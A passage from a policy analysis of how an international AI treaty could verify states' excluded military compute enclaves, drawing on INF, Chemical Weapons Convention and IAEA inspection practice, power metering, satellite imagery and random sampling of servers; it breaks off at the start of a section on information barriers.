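When a defence ministry rents a closed room in a commercial data centre, the excluded stock grows although no chip has moved, so inspectors have no shipment to seal or follow. The treaty should treat the start of the contract as an arrival and the end as a return, with the same 14 days' notice. Before the room closes, inspectors would check the serial numbers of the chips in their racks and confirm that only cables the treaty allows connect them to the rest of the building. They would check the same chips again when the contract ends.

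In the running example, the state could rent only 80 H100-equivalents before reaching its cap. The room holding the rented chips would also be a third enclave, and the cap clause permits only two.

When a state rents chips abroad, it may be unclear whose cap they count against. If the treaty assigns chips only by territory, a state could fill its own enclaves and then rent closed rooms from an ally with no military AI programme and an unused allowance. INFCIRC/153 extends safeguards to peaceful nuclear activities within a state's territory, under its jurisdiction or "carried out under its control anywhere". An AI treaty could use similar words to count closed chips against the state whose armed forces control them. The host country would remove the chips from its register and record which ledger now includes them, so that the two accounts could be compared.

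### Emergency transfers

A state cannot give 14 days' notice before moving chips away from a fire, flood or attack. The MIRI draft lets a state move chips at once for reasons of safety or security, provided it notifies the treaty's bodies "as soon as practicable". The technical body then verifies that the transfer happened as the state reported.

An enclave needs a tighter version of this rule, because a state could invent an emergency to bring in extra chips. The treaty could allow emergency transfers out of an enclave or between enclaves, but never from the inspected inventory into an enclave, so the national total of excluded chips would stay the same or fall. The treaty could also replace "as soon as practicable" with a fixed time, such as 48 hours.

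Suppose a fire breaks out at the second enclave and the state moves all 2,000 chips to the first, which still has the 2,920 H100s it held before any replacement. The total remains 4,920, but the first enclave now exceeds its limit of 3,000 by 1,920 chips. The treaty could suspend that limit for 30 days while the state repairs the damage. In that time the combined chips could perform about 1.3 × 10^25 operations, or 13% of the higher training threshold.

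Chips lost in the emergency are harder to account for. If an enemy missile destroys 1,000 chips and leaves no recognisable remains, inspectors cannot certify the destruction, so the state would have to keep counting chips it no longer has. But if the treaty accepted the state's word, the state could use any explosion as an excuse to hide 1,000 chips and ask for replacements. As a compromise, the treaty could let the state add replacements to its inspected inventory immediately, but move them into an enclave only after investigators had examined the site.

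### Chips that predate the treaty

All these entries depend on the opening stock. If the state leaves 2,000 chips out of its first declaration, every later total will be too low by 2,000, however carefully inspectors check the deliveries.

The nuclear record suggests that accounting is weakest for what states never declare. Baker found no case in which a country diverted a significant quantity of nuclear material from a facility under the NPT's comprehensive safeguards, but the same system repeatedly failed to detect undeclared facilities. AI chips would start from a worse position. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* notes that millions already exist and that nobody appears to have tracked them centrally. New chips are much easier to track, because fewer than 20 factories make the most advanced ones.

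Scher and colleagues propose to find existing chips by locating the largest clusters first. Authorities would locate clusters above 10,000 H100-equivalents on the first day, those above 1,000 by the tenth day and those above 100 by the hundredth, and would take up to two years to find the rest. Both enclaves in the running example hold more than 1,000, so they would have to be recorded by the tenth day. Investigators would rely heavily on several years of sales records from chip makers and server companies. Scher and colleagues expect these records to cover even secret government programmes, which probably bought their chips through traceable channels at some point.

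Sales records would also let the inspecting side check the opening stock without entering an enclave. It could add up all the chips the state ever received, then subtract those in the inspected inventory and any that were exported or destroyed. The remainder should match the excluded stock. For example, if suppliers delivered 1 million H100-equivalents and inspectors can account for 995,400, the remaining 4,600 match the state's declaration.

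Real records would be less precise. If the sales total is accurate to within 1%, the true figure could be 10,000 higher or lower, which is twice the cap. Smuggling adds to the uncertainty. Scher and colleagues think that between 100,000 and 1 million H100s have probably already entered China illegally, or 20 to 200 times the excluded stock in the running example. INFCIRC/153 requires the IAEA to report the amount of "material unaccounted for" together with the limits of accuracy, and an AI inspectorate should do the same. A government that read that its rival had 400 chips unaccounted for, give or take 10,000, would then know not to rely on the figure of 400.

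A grace period might encourage states and owners to declare more old chips. The treaty could let states correct their first declarations without penalty during the initial 120 days, and Scher and colleagues suggest paying owners who come forward, with a lower price for broken chips. Chips that turn up late should go into the inspected inventory, so that a state could not enlarge its excluded stock by hiding chips at the start and claiming to find them later.

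## Monitoring the perimeter and the power supply

Chips reach an enclave by road or rail, and they need electricity and cooling to run. Inspectors can watch all of this from outside the fence, without relying on the host state's records. They could use what they see to check the ledger, including the opening stock, which the state may have understated.

### Gate monitoring at Votkinsk and Magna

The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. It also let each country keep up to 30 inspectors around the clock outside one of the other's missile plants for up to 13 years. According to *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections*, part of an official American history, both teams arrived on 2 July 1988. The United States sent 24 inspectors to the Votkinsk Machine Building Plant, in a closed city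 in the Urals, and the Soviet Union sent 21 to a rocket motor plant in Magna, Utah. They could patrol the fence and watch the exits but could not enter the plants.

The Americans had the harder job because Votkinsk, which had assembled the banned SS-20, still assembled the SS-25, which the treaty allowed. The two missiles had similar first stages and left the plant in similar canisters and railcars. One difference was the second stage, which was 2.87 metres long on the SS-20 and 3.07 metres long on the SS-25. The inspectors therefore had to measure part of a missile inside a closed canister, and the Soviet Union did not want them to learn much else about the missile.

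The treaty's procedures sorted traffic by size. Large shipments left through one gate, and sensors covered the other exits, which were limited to two. The host had to declare any shipment big and heavy enough to contain a banned missile before it reached the gate. Inspectors could weigh and measure every departing vehicle, and they let the small ones go. If the host said that a large vehicle held no missile, the host had to prove it. If the host declared a missile, the Americans could X-ray the canister from outside. Eight times a year, they could also have a canister opened and look in without having the missile removed.

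Soviet inspectors at Magna used only a tape measure and a fixed rod to check whether any large cargo exceeded the dimensions of the first stage of a Pershing II, a banned American missile. Between 400 and 500 vehicles passed through the plant each week.

The more complicated equipment caused trouble. The inspectors at Votkinsk gave up the rail scales first, because they were hard to maintain, according to the magazine The American Conservative. The X-ray system, CargoScan, was not ready until early 1990, and Soviet officials still objected to its safety procedures and to the storage of its data. On 1 March they refused to let it scan a railcar. The car stood under American observation until 9 March, when the Soviets removed it unscanned and sent out two more. The Americans did get the first canister opened. Secretary of State James Baker protested personally to the Soviet foreign minister,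 according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Sends Arms Pact Protest to Soviets* (1990). Experts from both countries then spent five days at the plant revising the procedures, and CargoScan was working by the end of the month, almost 21 months after the inspectors arrived.

Gate monitoring under the INF Treaty ran until 31 May 2001, according to the Defense Threat Reduction Agency's *Making the World Safer*. The Moscow Times' *How 2 Cold War Foes Implemented the INF Treaty* explains that the Americans stayed at Votkinsk even longer because of START. Military rivals can evidently tolerate each other's inspectors at the gate of a secret factory for more than a decade. A drafter should still allow time for disputes about inspection machines, and should let inspectors open containers by hand whenever a machine is out of use.

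### Checking deliveries at an enclave

The inspecting side would have a post outside an enclave's main gate. The host would announce large vehicles in advance. A reasonable minimum would be the 30 minutes' notice in the U.S. Department of State's *Procedures for Continuous Monitoring*, written for START. A declared delivery of chips would go through the seal and serial-number checks that feed the ledger. The host would have to show that any other large delivery contained no AI chips.

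INF inspectors watched only what left the plants. An enclave needs checks in both directions, because a state could bring in undeclared chips or take declared ones out to a hidden cluster.

X-rays would be less useful than they were at Votkinsk, where the scanner had to measure only one length. A scan detailed enough to tell an AI server from an ordinary one might also expose encryption equipment in the same crate. The host would probably prefer to let inspectors open a few deliveries at random. Suppose 50 large deliveries a year supposedly contain no chips, and inspectors may open eight. If the host hides chips in one delivery, the inspectors have a 16% chance of finding them. If it hides chips in ten, they have an 86% chance of opening at least one of those.

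A bigger problem is that a bare AI chip, unlike a ballistic missile, fits in a rucksack. If staff smuggled in a total of ten chips a day, they would add 1,000 in 100 days. Foreign inspectors could search every bag, but an intelligence agency would be unlikely to agree to that. The host's own guards could do the searches instead, but they might be part of the scheme. The 1,000 chips would still need servers and about 1.6 megawatts of electricity.

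The INF Treaty also barred aircraft from landing inside the monitored perimeter except in emergencies. An enclave would need the same rule. This would be awkward on an air base, which is another reason to keep enclaves apart from other military sites.

### From megawatts to chips

A power meter outside the fence can put an upper limit on the number of chips running inside:

most chips that can run = metered power ÷ lowest plausible power per chip

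Help Net Security's *AI sovereignty makes data centers strategic targets for cyber operations* reports that the Anthropic-Amazon data centre in New Carlisle, Indiana, draws about 751 megawatts and runs the equivalent of about 471,000 high-end processors, or roughly 1.6 kilowatts per processor. At that rate, the 5,000 chips in the running example would draw about 8 megawatts.

The figures match their probable source, Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* (2026), which estimates that in early 2026 the site had 471,000 H100-equivalents and 626 megawatts of power for its computing equipment. Adding 20% for cooling and other overheads gives 751 megawatts, or about 1.6 kilowatts per H100-equivalent. The site uses Amazon's Trainium2 chips, which are each slower than an H100, so this is not the power per physical chip. The site has since grown to about 818,000 H100-equivalents.

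The estimate is similar for actual H100s. A server with eight of them draws up to 10.2 kilowatts, or about 1.3 kilowatts per chip, according to *The Environmental Cost of Digital Sovereignty* (2026). With overheads of 20% to 80%, 5,000 H100s would need between 7.7 and 11.5 megawatts. Koopmanschap and Barten's rule of thumb gave 5 megawatts, which is less than the H100 servers can draw even before overheads, so the rule suits newer hardware better.

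Calculating an upper limit requires assuming that the state uses its electricity efficiently. The next table shows how many H100-equivalents could be running when the meter reads 8 megawatts.

| Assumption | Most H100-equivalents running |
|---|---|
| 1.6 kilowatts each | 5,000 |
| Meter reads 2% too low | 5,100 |
| Overheads of 9% instead of 20% | 5,500 |
| A hidden 2-megawatt generator | 6,250 |
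| More efficient chips, 1.15 kilowatts each | 7,000 |
| All four changes together | 9,700 |

The 2% error and the generator are illustrative. Google's data centres averaged overheads of 9% in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Methodology*. The figure for efficient chips comes from Epoch AI's projection for New Carlisle, where new buildings with Trainium3 chips should add 928,000 H100-equivalents and 888 megawatts of power for computing by 2028.

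A state that exploited everything in the table could reach 10^26 FLOP in 121 days instead of 234. The ledger narrows this gap because it records the type of every chip that enters openly. If it lists only H100s, the inspecting side need not assume that more efficient chips are present unless it suspects smuggling.

Other equipment on the same meter makes the reading harder to interpret. If 2 of the 8 megawatts run offices and a radar, only 6 are left for chips. The limit of 5,000 chips still holds, but the state could later switch off that equipment and power another 1,250 chips without changing the meter reading. The AI chips should therefore have their own supply and their own meter.

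Generators are harder to deal with. Data centres keep them for power cuts, and Epoch AI finds that operators often install enough to carry the full load. An enclave with an 8-megawatt grid connection might therefore also have 8 megawatts of diesel generators, and it could power twice as many chips by running both. The treaty could require the generators to feed through the same meter as the grid. Inspectors at the gate could also watch for fuel deliveries. A diesel engine burns roughly a quarter of a litre per kilowatt-hour, so a hidden 2-megawatt generator would need about 12,000 litres a day.

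A meter cannot detect chips that are switched off. Epoch AI estimates that data centres draw on average only 60–80% of their capacity, so even a compliant enclave would usually hold more chips than its meter reading suggests. The parties could limit the supply itself by using transformers and cables too small to carry more than 8 megawatts. The state could still keep extra chips in a storeroom, in breach of its cap, but it could not run all its chips at once.

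### Satellites and thermal images

Epoch AI's researchers look for large data centres in satellite images by their cooling equipment, rows of backup generators and electrical substations. They then estimate the power from the cooling:

computing power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

At one Google building in Omaha, they counted seven cooling towers with two fans each and calculated a capacity of 210.5 megawatts, which almost exactly matched the figure in a permit. They expect 80% of their power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. With that margin, an estimate of 5,000 chips gives a range of about 3,600 to 7,000, and uncertainty about the type of chip would widen it.

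The method can also produce large errors. The researchers once calculated 1.5 gigawatts for a Microsoft site because they had mistaken its condensers for cooling towers. The method can't be used at New Carlisle, which ranks first in Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), because the site has no external cooling equipment to count.

Thermal images help because nearly all the electricity a chip uses becomes heat. Epoch AI sometimes uses drones with thermal cameras to find out whether a site is operating and what equipment it has. At an enclave, more heat than the metered power could produce would point to a hidden generator or cable. But the host would have to let the drone fly, and the host could release some of the heat into a river.

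Small secret sites would still be hard to find. Epoch AI acknowledges that its searches may miss many data centres below 100 megawatts. Those searches also rely on news reports, permits and company statements, which a secret site would not produce. The first-day search that Scher and colleagues propose implies that sites of 10,000 H100-equivalents can be found. Such a site would draw about 16 megawatts, more than the 10 megawatts at which satellite detection becomes reliable. The search would also use supply-chain records, power monitoring, whistleblowers and intelligence agencies, so it would not depend on satellites alone. The enclaves in the running example would draw only 4.8 megawatts with 3,000 chips and 3.2 megawatts with 2,000.

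The cap clause requires the state to declare its enclaves, so satellites would mainly have to detect growth. Doubling an enclave of 3,000 chips would require cooling for another 4.8 megawatts, and new equipment on that scale may be visible even if the building looks unchanged. An AI treaty could also require the host to uncover its cooling units and generators on request, much as the Soviet Union displayed its SS-25 missiles. The Los Angeles Times (1989) reported that six times in one year, at American request, Soviet crews wheeled out the missiles and opened the garage roofs for 12 hours so that satellites could photograph them.

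### Estimating operations from electricity

The cap clause also limits yearly operations, which cannot be determined from the number of running chips alone. An appendix to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes three ways to use analogue sensors to account for computing. These sensors measure physical quantities such as power without reading any data.

Two of these methods rely on the jobs that the operator declares. In the first, inspectors could verify the declared jobs, assume that they ran efficiently, and calculate how many chip-hours they needed. Any chip-hours left over would need an explanation. In the second, inspectors could check whether the pattern of power use over time matched the declared jobs. Neither method works at an enclave, where the state declares no jobs.

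The remaining method converts power into operations:

total operations = ∫ P(t) × e(t) dt

Here P is the chips' power draw at each moment and e is the number of operations they perform per unit of energy. Power is easy to measure, but e depends on the number format, the amount of data moving in and out of memory, the temperature and the chip's clock speed. Power rises faster than speed when an operator turns up the clock, so a state with extra chips could run them slowly and get more operations from the same electricity. The same power readings may also correspond to different numbers of operations depending on whether the chips were training a model or running one.

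A chip's utilisation can vary from below 1% to around 90%. At the 50% assumed so far in the running example, the yearly limit of 5 × 10^25 operations takes about 22 gigawatt-hours of electricity, and a run of 10^26 takes about 45. If the chips reached 90% at the same power, 22 gigawatt-hours would yield 9 × 10^25 operations.

To be safe, the inspecting side could assume 90% and allow only 12.5 gigawatt-hours a year. But an enclave that drew 60% of its capacity, as an ordinary data centre might, would use 42 gigawatt-hours and break the limit, even if its analysts' queries involved few operations. A limit on electricity would therefore either permit too much training or severely restrict legitimate work. The parties would do better to use it only until they have devices that count operations at the chips.

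More detailed power measurements would help, because inspectors would not have to subtract the power that cooling and other equipment uses. But while a whole site may need only a few standard meters, measuring every chip could require thousands of sensors, one between each chip and its power supply. The host would also have to admit the people who install and check the sensors.

Outside meters raise fewer objections. The parties could seal them against tampering and have inspectors read the logs on site under the host's supervision, as the IAEA does with its instruments. The host could open a random sample of the devices to check for hidden functions. Inspectors would still need some access to look for power cables that bypass the meter.

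### What a power trace reveals about military activity

*AI Sovereignty* (Clancy and Naugle, 2026) describes training as long, intensive computation with fairly predictable power use, and inference as a more variable load. A power trace, which records consumption from moment to moment, might therefore help inspectors recognise a forbidden training run. A careful state could try to disguise the run by pausing it at irregular intervals.

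The same record of power use could expose military activity. If analysts use the chips more when they are preparing an operation, a rival could see the load rise the night before an attack. After several months it would also know what a normal week looked like and how quickly the agency reacted to a crisis. The location of the power supply is sensitive too, because an enemy that knew where an enclave's substation was could disable the chips without hitting the building. Clancy and Naugle report that Iran targeted two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates on 1 March 2026.

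Averaging the readings would hide much of the detail. A daily average removes the pattern of shifts, and a monthly average also removes most short surges, though a long crisis would remain visible. How much averaging the treaty can allow depends on the training threshold. Suppose an enclave system with 8 megawatts of capacity normally draws 4.8. A run of 10^24 FLOP at full power would last 2.3 days and raise the monthly average by about 5%, which nobody would notice. Even a weekly average would rise by only 22%, about what a busy week might produce. A run of 10^26 FLOP would keep the load at 8 megawatts for nearly eight months, so each full monthly reading would be 67% above normal.

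Monthly averages would therefore reveal a fast run at the higher threshold, but they could miss a slow one. If the state replaced some of its military work with training and kept the total load at 4.8 megawatts, the readings would not change. The run would take at least 390 days if power rose in proportion to computing, and before crossing the threshold it would break only the yearly limit on operations.

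The host could also hide its activity by running meaningless jobs whenever demand fell, so that the meter always read 8 megawatts. The inspecting side would then have to assume that the chips were doing useful work all year, which would be enough to pass the higher threshold. Batteries would hide the activity better, because they could smooth the load over a few hours without adding to the total.

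In a crisis, a government may want to withhold even the monthly average. The treaty could let it delay a reading by up to 30 days while the sealed meter kept recording. This delay would be tolerable at the higher threshold, but at the lower one the 5,000 chips could finish a dozen forbidden runs before anyone read the meter.

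## Inspecting closed sites with restricted access and cleared escorts

Someone has to go inside a closed site to check for idle chips, which a power meter cannot detect, and to find out what was already in the building when the treaty began, which inspectors at the gate cannot tell. The cap clause lets the host state and the inspecting side agree in writing on limited visits to count chips. These visits usually use managed access, meaning inspection under agreed restrictions that protect the host's secrets. For example, the host may cover equipment or choose the route. Its escorts stay with the inspectors throughout.

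The Chemical Weapons Convention sets out managed access in its rules for challenge inspections, which are in Part X of its Verification Annex. The annex is as legally binding as the convention's articles, according to the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Convention*.

### How a chemical challenge inspection works

A state that suspects another of cheating sends a request to the OPCW's Director-General and Executive Council. According to the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*, the request must describe the suspected breach and the information behind the suspicion. The Director-General chooses a team from specially designated inspectors. No citizen of the accusing or accused state may join the team, but the accusing state sends an observer, who can make recommendations to the team and contact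 the accusing state's embassy throughout.

The accusing state also proposes a perimeter around the site. The perimeter must run at least 10 metres outside any building and may not cut through an existing security fence. If the host rejects it, the host must propose another that encloses the whole requested area. The two sides then negotiate at the site for up to 72 hours, and if they fail to agree, the host's perimeter becomes final. The host gains little from setting the final perimeter, because it must still give the inspectors access within the original one.

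Trucks could remove evidence while the two sides argue, so the host must start recording departing vehicles. The inspectors take over when they reach the perimeter. They may photograph and film the traffic, and inspect departing vehicles under managed access. They may not search people, departing private cars, or anything entering the site.

| Step | Time limit |
|---|---|
| Host learns the location | At least 12 hours before the team arrives in the country |
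| Host starts recording departing vehicles | 12 hours after arrival |
| Host accepts the perimeter or proposes another | 24 hours after arrival |
| Team reaches the perimeter | 36 hours after arrival |
| Team enters the site | 108 hours after arrival |
| Inspection ends | After 84 hours, unless the host agrees to more |
| Team submits a preliminary report | 72 hours after it returns to base |
| Host receives the draft final report | 20 days after the inspection |

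Before the inspectors go in, the host gives them a scale map and points out what it considers sensitive. The inspectors write a plan and should start with the least intrusive methods. The host may remove papers, cover equipment, log off computers and limit chemical analysis to checking whether listed chemicals are present. If it has many sensitive buildings, it can ask the inspectors to pick some at random, and it can do the same for rooms inside a building.

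The host must allow the "greatest degree of access", subject to its constitutional duties on property and searches. It may protect national security, but it may not use that right to hide a breach. When it refuses full access, it must make every reasonable effort to resolve the suspicion another way, such as lifting part of a cover or letting an inspector look into a room from the doorway. Nobody can force the host to do this, but the inspectors' report must assess how far it cooperated.

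These time limits would be too long for computing sites. At an undeclared site, the host can have five days between learning the location and admitting the inspectors. In that time, the 5,000 chips in the running example could perform 2.1 × 10^24 operations, twice the lower training threshold. At most declared facilities, the host has only 24 hours to bring inspectors to the perimeter, and the briefing can last no more than three hours. This faster access is a good reason to make states declare their enclaves, but even 27 hours is ample time to delete a model and its logs.

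Part X also lets the host cover its computers. This does little to hinder chemical inspectors, because the evidence they need is usually elsewhere. An AI treaty that copied the rule would let the host cover the equipment that inspectors came to count.

### A procedure that no state has used

Gade (2013), a former chief inspector at the OPCW, calls the challenge inspection the most significant part of the Chemical Weapons Convention. Yet no state had requested one by July 2025, 28 years after the convention came into force, according to the OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025). States have instead asked for missions that the OPCW designs case by case, which it has carried out over the past decade in Syria, Iraq, Malaysia, Ukraine and elsewhere.

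States also use a milder procedure in Article IX, which lets them ask another state for clarification. France, Germany, the Netherlands, Sweden and the United Kingdom filed a joint request on 5 March 2026, and Russia replied eight days later, according to OPCW's *Circulation of Note Verbale No. 2026-0164524* (2026). France was still writing to the Executive Council about the matter in May.

Other governments have used the same article to ask about allegations that Sudan's army used chemical weapons. According to *Soudan* (2026), a report by the Sudanese state news agency SUNA, the OPCW's Director-General said in November that no state had yet supported the allegations with detailed information or documented evidence. A challenge inspection would have required the accuser to submit the information behind its suspicion.

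A government that requests a challenge inspection accuses another state in front of the whole Executive Council, and it looks foolish if the inspectors find nothing. Panda (2026) judges in *Trust, but P(verify)* that the main obstacles to strong nuclear verification have also been political, although the available technology has set limits too.

Inspections also face practical obstacles. By the end of May 2025, 51 of the convention's 193 members had not told the OPCW where an inspection team should enter the country. Another 107 had supplied no information about the radio frequencies that inspectors could use. An AI treaty with tighter deadlines would need visas, entry points and flight clearances in place before it took effect.

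A drafter should therefore not rely on challenge inspections to check enclaves. The written agreement for each enclave could provide for a few visits a year that require no accusation. In the running example, the inspecting side may make four, each at 48 hours' notice. These visits come close to the routine inspection that the exclusion was meant to prevent, so the agreement would let inspectors check only the number and type of chips and the cables between them, not the work the chips do.

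### Managed access in nuclear inspections

The IAEA already visits sites without accusing a state of anything. Its Model Additional Protocol of 1997 usually requires 24 hours' notice, but two hours can be enough for another building at a site where inspectors are already present.

Article 7 of the protocol allows managed access to prevent the spread of information that would help others build nuclear weapons, to meet safety or physical protection requirements, and to protect commercial secrets. The restrictions must not stop the agency from obtaining credible assurance that the place has no undeclared nuclear material or activities. A state that cannot admit inspectors to certain places must make every reasonable effort to satisfy the agency in another way, for example at an adjacent location.

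The nuclear rules are quicker than Part X and easier to use, since no government has to accuse another. But military secrecy is not one of the three purposes in Article 7, and the United States added its own exclusion for national security. Panda distinguishes the IAEA's checks on civilian programmes from arms control verification, in which states check one another's compliance with agreed limits. A visit to a military enclave is arms control verification, so the host will assume that a rival's intelligence service will learn whatever the inspectors see.

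An enclave agreement could combine the Additional Protocol's right to visit without an accusation with Part X's detailed list of what the host may cover and what it owes the inspectors in return.

### Who goes in

The parties would exchange lists of inspectors in advance. The host could strike a name until it receives notice of a visit, but not afterwards, when it could use an objection to delay the inspection. Eight inspectors, four for each enclave, would be enough for the work described below. The inspectors would hold no security clearance from the host. Their escorts would need full clearance, because they have to check each room before the inspectors enter and recognise when a question touches on something secret.

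Guidance from India's National Authority for the Chemical Weapons Convention asks escorts to protect a facility's confidential information and also to clear up any doubts that arise during the inspection. These duties can conflict, and a security officer from the enclave would naturally put secrecy first. For chemical inspections at American civilian sites, the Code of Federal Regulations' *General Information and Overview of the Chemical Weapons Convention Regulations (CWCR)* (2006) puts someone from outside the site, a representative of the Department of Commerce, in charge of the government team that accompanies the inspectors.

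Those rules do not apply to Defense and Energy Department facilities, but an AI treaty could use the same arrangement at enclaves. An official from the host's treaty office would lead the escorts and could overrule the enclave's security officer. The official would have reason to do so, because the treaty office has to explain every refusal to the other parties.

### What the host covers and what inspectors carry

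During the 48 hours before the visit, the host clears papers from desks, turns off screens and covers encryption equipment, storage drives and labels that reveal project names. It must not cover the AI servers' casings or the cables between servers. The agreement could also adapt the size rule from the gate at Votkinsk, so that the host must show that any covered object large enough to hold an eight-chip server does not contain one.

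Inspectors leave their phones, watches and laptops at the gate. They bring paper forms, torches, tape measures, scales and numbered seals. They also bring two of each instrument. The host picks one to take apart, and the inspectors use the other. Chemical weapons inspectors have a right to use their own two-way radios, but no intelligence agency would want a foreign transmitter beside classified computers. The team could instead use a telephone line that the host provides at the entrance.

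Only the host's technicians touch the equipment. They also take any photographs, with a camera that stays at the enclave, and both sides look at each picture before the inspectors receive a print. The inspectors record the number of servers in each room, the serial numbers they have read and the condition of any seals. For everything else, Part X usefully bars inspectors from seeking or documenting information that is clearly unrelated to the suspected breach, and from keeping irrelevant material that they collect by accident.

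### Choosing servers at random

The 5,000 chips in the running example fill 625 servers of eight chips each, with 375 servers at the first enclave and 250 at the second. Inspectors can count the casings in a few hours. Opening every server would take far longer and interrupt the enclave's work, so they open a random sample.

The size of the sample depends on how many wrong servers the inspecting side is willing to miss. Suppose M of the N servers differ from the declaration. If inspectors open n servers, each wrong server has a chance of 1 − n/N of staying out of the sample. The chance that all of them stay out is about:

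(1 − n/N)^M

For 95% confidence of finding at least one, that chance must be no more than 0.05. Solving for n gives:

n ≈ N × (1 − 0.05^(1/M))

If 63 of the 625 servers are wrong, or about a tenth, then:

n ≈ 625 × (1 − 0.05^(1/63)) ≈ 29

The formula is approximate and slightly conservative. An exact calculation gives 29 servers a 95.7% chance of including at least one of the 63. The required sample grows quickly as the violations to be detected get smaller.

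| Wrong servers | Chips in them | Servers to open |
|---|---|---|
| 125 | 1,000 | 15 |
| 63 | 504 | 29 |
| 25 | 200 | 71 |
| 10 | 80 | 162 |
| 1 | 8 | 594 |

Inspectors visit both enclaves on the same day, and no server may move until they finish. They choose 29 servers by drawing numbered tokens from a bag of 625 that both sides have checked. On average, 17 of these servers will be in the first enclave and 12 in the second. The host then stops the work on them, turns them off and removes their storage drives behind a screen. A technician opens each casing on a bench, and an inspector counts the chips and compares their serial numbers with the ledger. At half an hour per server, with a separate team at each enclave, the inspection at the first would take about eight and a half hours. The 29 servers hold 232 chips, so less than 5% of the excluded stock is out of use at any time.

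Serial numbers can be forged, and a stronger processor could carry an H100's label. The heat sink hides the processor, so the technician should remove the heat sink from one chip in each opened server. This takes longer and may damage a few chips. The treaty could let the host replace the damaged ones without waiting out the usual 14-day notice period.

### What 29 correct servers prove

If all 29 servers match the ledger, inspectors can report with 95% confidence that fewer than 63 servers differ from the declaration, but not that none do. If the state had put chips equivalent to 2.5 H100s each into 62 servers, it would hold about 5,740 H100-equivalents, and the time it needs to reach 10^26 FLOP would fall from 234 days to 204, which the other parties could probably accept.

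Inspectors can detect smaller violations by visiting repeatedly. If ten servers are in violation, inspectors have a 38% chance of finding at least one in a single visit. Over four visits, with a new sample each time, the chance rises to 85%, provided the state leaves the ten servers in place.

The sample covers only the servers that inspectors can see, and random selection is a poor way to find a hidden hall. Suppose the first enclave has 20 other rooms and the state has put 63 undeclared servers in one of them. Inspectors who chose five rooms at random would have a 25% chance of finding the servers, and for 95% confidence they would need to look into 19. They should look into all 20 from the doorway, which takes a few minutes per room. Sixty-three servers would fill at least a dozen racks and draw about 640 kilowatts when running, so the host would find it hard to pass them off as office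 equipment.

Inspectors cannot tell what the chips have been doing, because a training run leaves no trace on the processors and the host has removed the drives. They also cannot check whether the site has stayed within the yearly limit on operations.

Inspectors can check the wiring, which affects what the chips can do together. They can follow the cables from the servers to the point where they leave the enclave and confirm that the equipment there cannot send more than 10 megabits a second. If the parties had also agreed to divide the chips into groups of 128 with slow links between them, the inspectors could confirm that too. The host could rewire the hall after they left, so the inspectors should seal the connections and check the seals on the next visit.

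### What escorts may refuse

An escort may refuse to answer a question, open a door or uncover an object, but must give a reason and offer something in exchange. For example, if a selected server contains a secret component, a technician could cover it and show the inspectors only the AI chips.

The host should have no right to refuse a selected server outright. With 63 wrong servers among the 625, a sample of 29 will include about three on average. If the host could withdraw one selected server without penalty, it would withdraw a wrong one, and the chance of detection would fall from 96% to 81%. If it could withdraw two, the chance would fall to 58%. An escort unaware of the violation might find each refusal reasonable.

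Both sides should write down each dispute in a joint log when it happens. The entry would record what the inspector asked for, why the escort refused, what the escort offered instead, and whether the inspector accepted. Both team leaders would sign the entry, and either could add a statement. If a server is still in dispute at the end of the day, the inspectors would seal it, and the host would have 72 hours to find another way to show what it contains.

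After that, the server's chips would count in the ledger as the most powerful type on the market until the host resolved the question. Eight chips at 2.5 H100-equivalents each would use up 20 units of the cap instead of eight. The penalty would be small for one server but large for a hundred. It would apply without a vote, so the host could not block it.

### Whether visits amount to espionage

Scher and colleagues include leaks of sensitive information among the risks of their proposal. An inspector in an enclave could memorise the layout, the guards' routines, the faces of the staff and the models of the network equipment. A rival could use the layout to plan an attack and the equipment models to look for software weaknesses. An inspector might also try to plant a listening device.

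Governments have abused inspections before. In the 1990s a United Nations commission, UNSCOM, searched Iraq for banned weapons. American newspapers reported in 1999 that US intelligence had used the commission's work as cover to eavesdrop on Iraqi military communications. Iraq had made such accusations for years, and after these reports other governments could no longer dismiss them as an excuse for obstruction.

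The usual reply is that preparation and escorts limit the loss of secrets. Governments tested this before they signed the Chemical Weapons Convention. The papers of the Conference on Disarmament, where they negotiated the convention, include a Spanish report from June 1992 on a trial challenge inspection. But trials are better at showing whether the procedures work than whether they would stop a spy, because the friendly officials who play the inspectors have little reason to steal anything.

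Real inspections are better evidence. OPCW inspectors have been going to Porton Down for years, and Soviet and American inspectors spent over a decade at the gates of each other's missile plants. The hosts would presumably have objected more forcefully if they had been losing important secrets, though a host may never find out what a visitor learned. The American inspectors at Votkinsk also stayed outside the plant, and the chemical inspectors came from an international organisation rather than a rival state. An enclave visit would be more like letting a rival's engineers into a working intelligence centre, and there is little public evidence about how much they would learn there.

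UNSCOM's methods would be harder to use at an enclave. Its inspectors travelled around Iraq with their own communications equipment. Enclave inspectors would touch nothing and carry no electronics except instruments that the host had already sampled. These rules protect the data on the chips well but do little to protect the building's layout, which an inspector can remember without equipment.

Inspectors learn most of the layout on their first visit. At a new enclave, that visit could take place after the chips arrive but before any classified data does. The host would have little to cover, and inspectors could examine every room and cable. Later visits could follow a short fixed route and check only for changes. At an existing enclave, the host would have to cover equipment from the start, so the first inspection would be riskier for the host and inspectors would learn less from it.

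A host needs notice to protect its secrets, but it could use the same time to hide a violation. The length of notice hardly matters for detecting a forbidden training run, because the host could delete the files in minutes. Hiding the wrong chips is much harder if inspectors already watch the gate. To conceal 63 altered servers within 48 hours, the state would need 504 genuine H100s with the right serial numbers already inside, and would then have to hide the chips it removed. The inspecting side can therefore give 48 hours' notice without making its chip count much less reliable.

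## Using information barriers from warhead verification on classified training

Inspectors cannot establish what an enclave has been computing by counting chips and reading power meters. They could find out from the code, data and job logs, but the exclusion exists to protect those. Nuclear inspectors face a similar problem when a state dismantles warheads. They must confirm that the container holds a real warhead, because the state could otherwise destroy a dummy and keep the weapon. But they must not learn how the warhead works. The NPT also makes this secrecy a legal duty, since it forbids nuclear-weapon states to help countries without nuclear weapons make them.

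The usual solution is an information barrier, a device that measures something secret and shows inspectors only an agreed answer, such as pass or fail. The parties to an AI treaty could place one between an enclave's records and the inspectors.

### Checking agreed attributes

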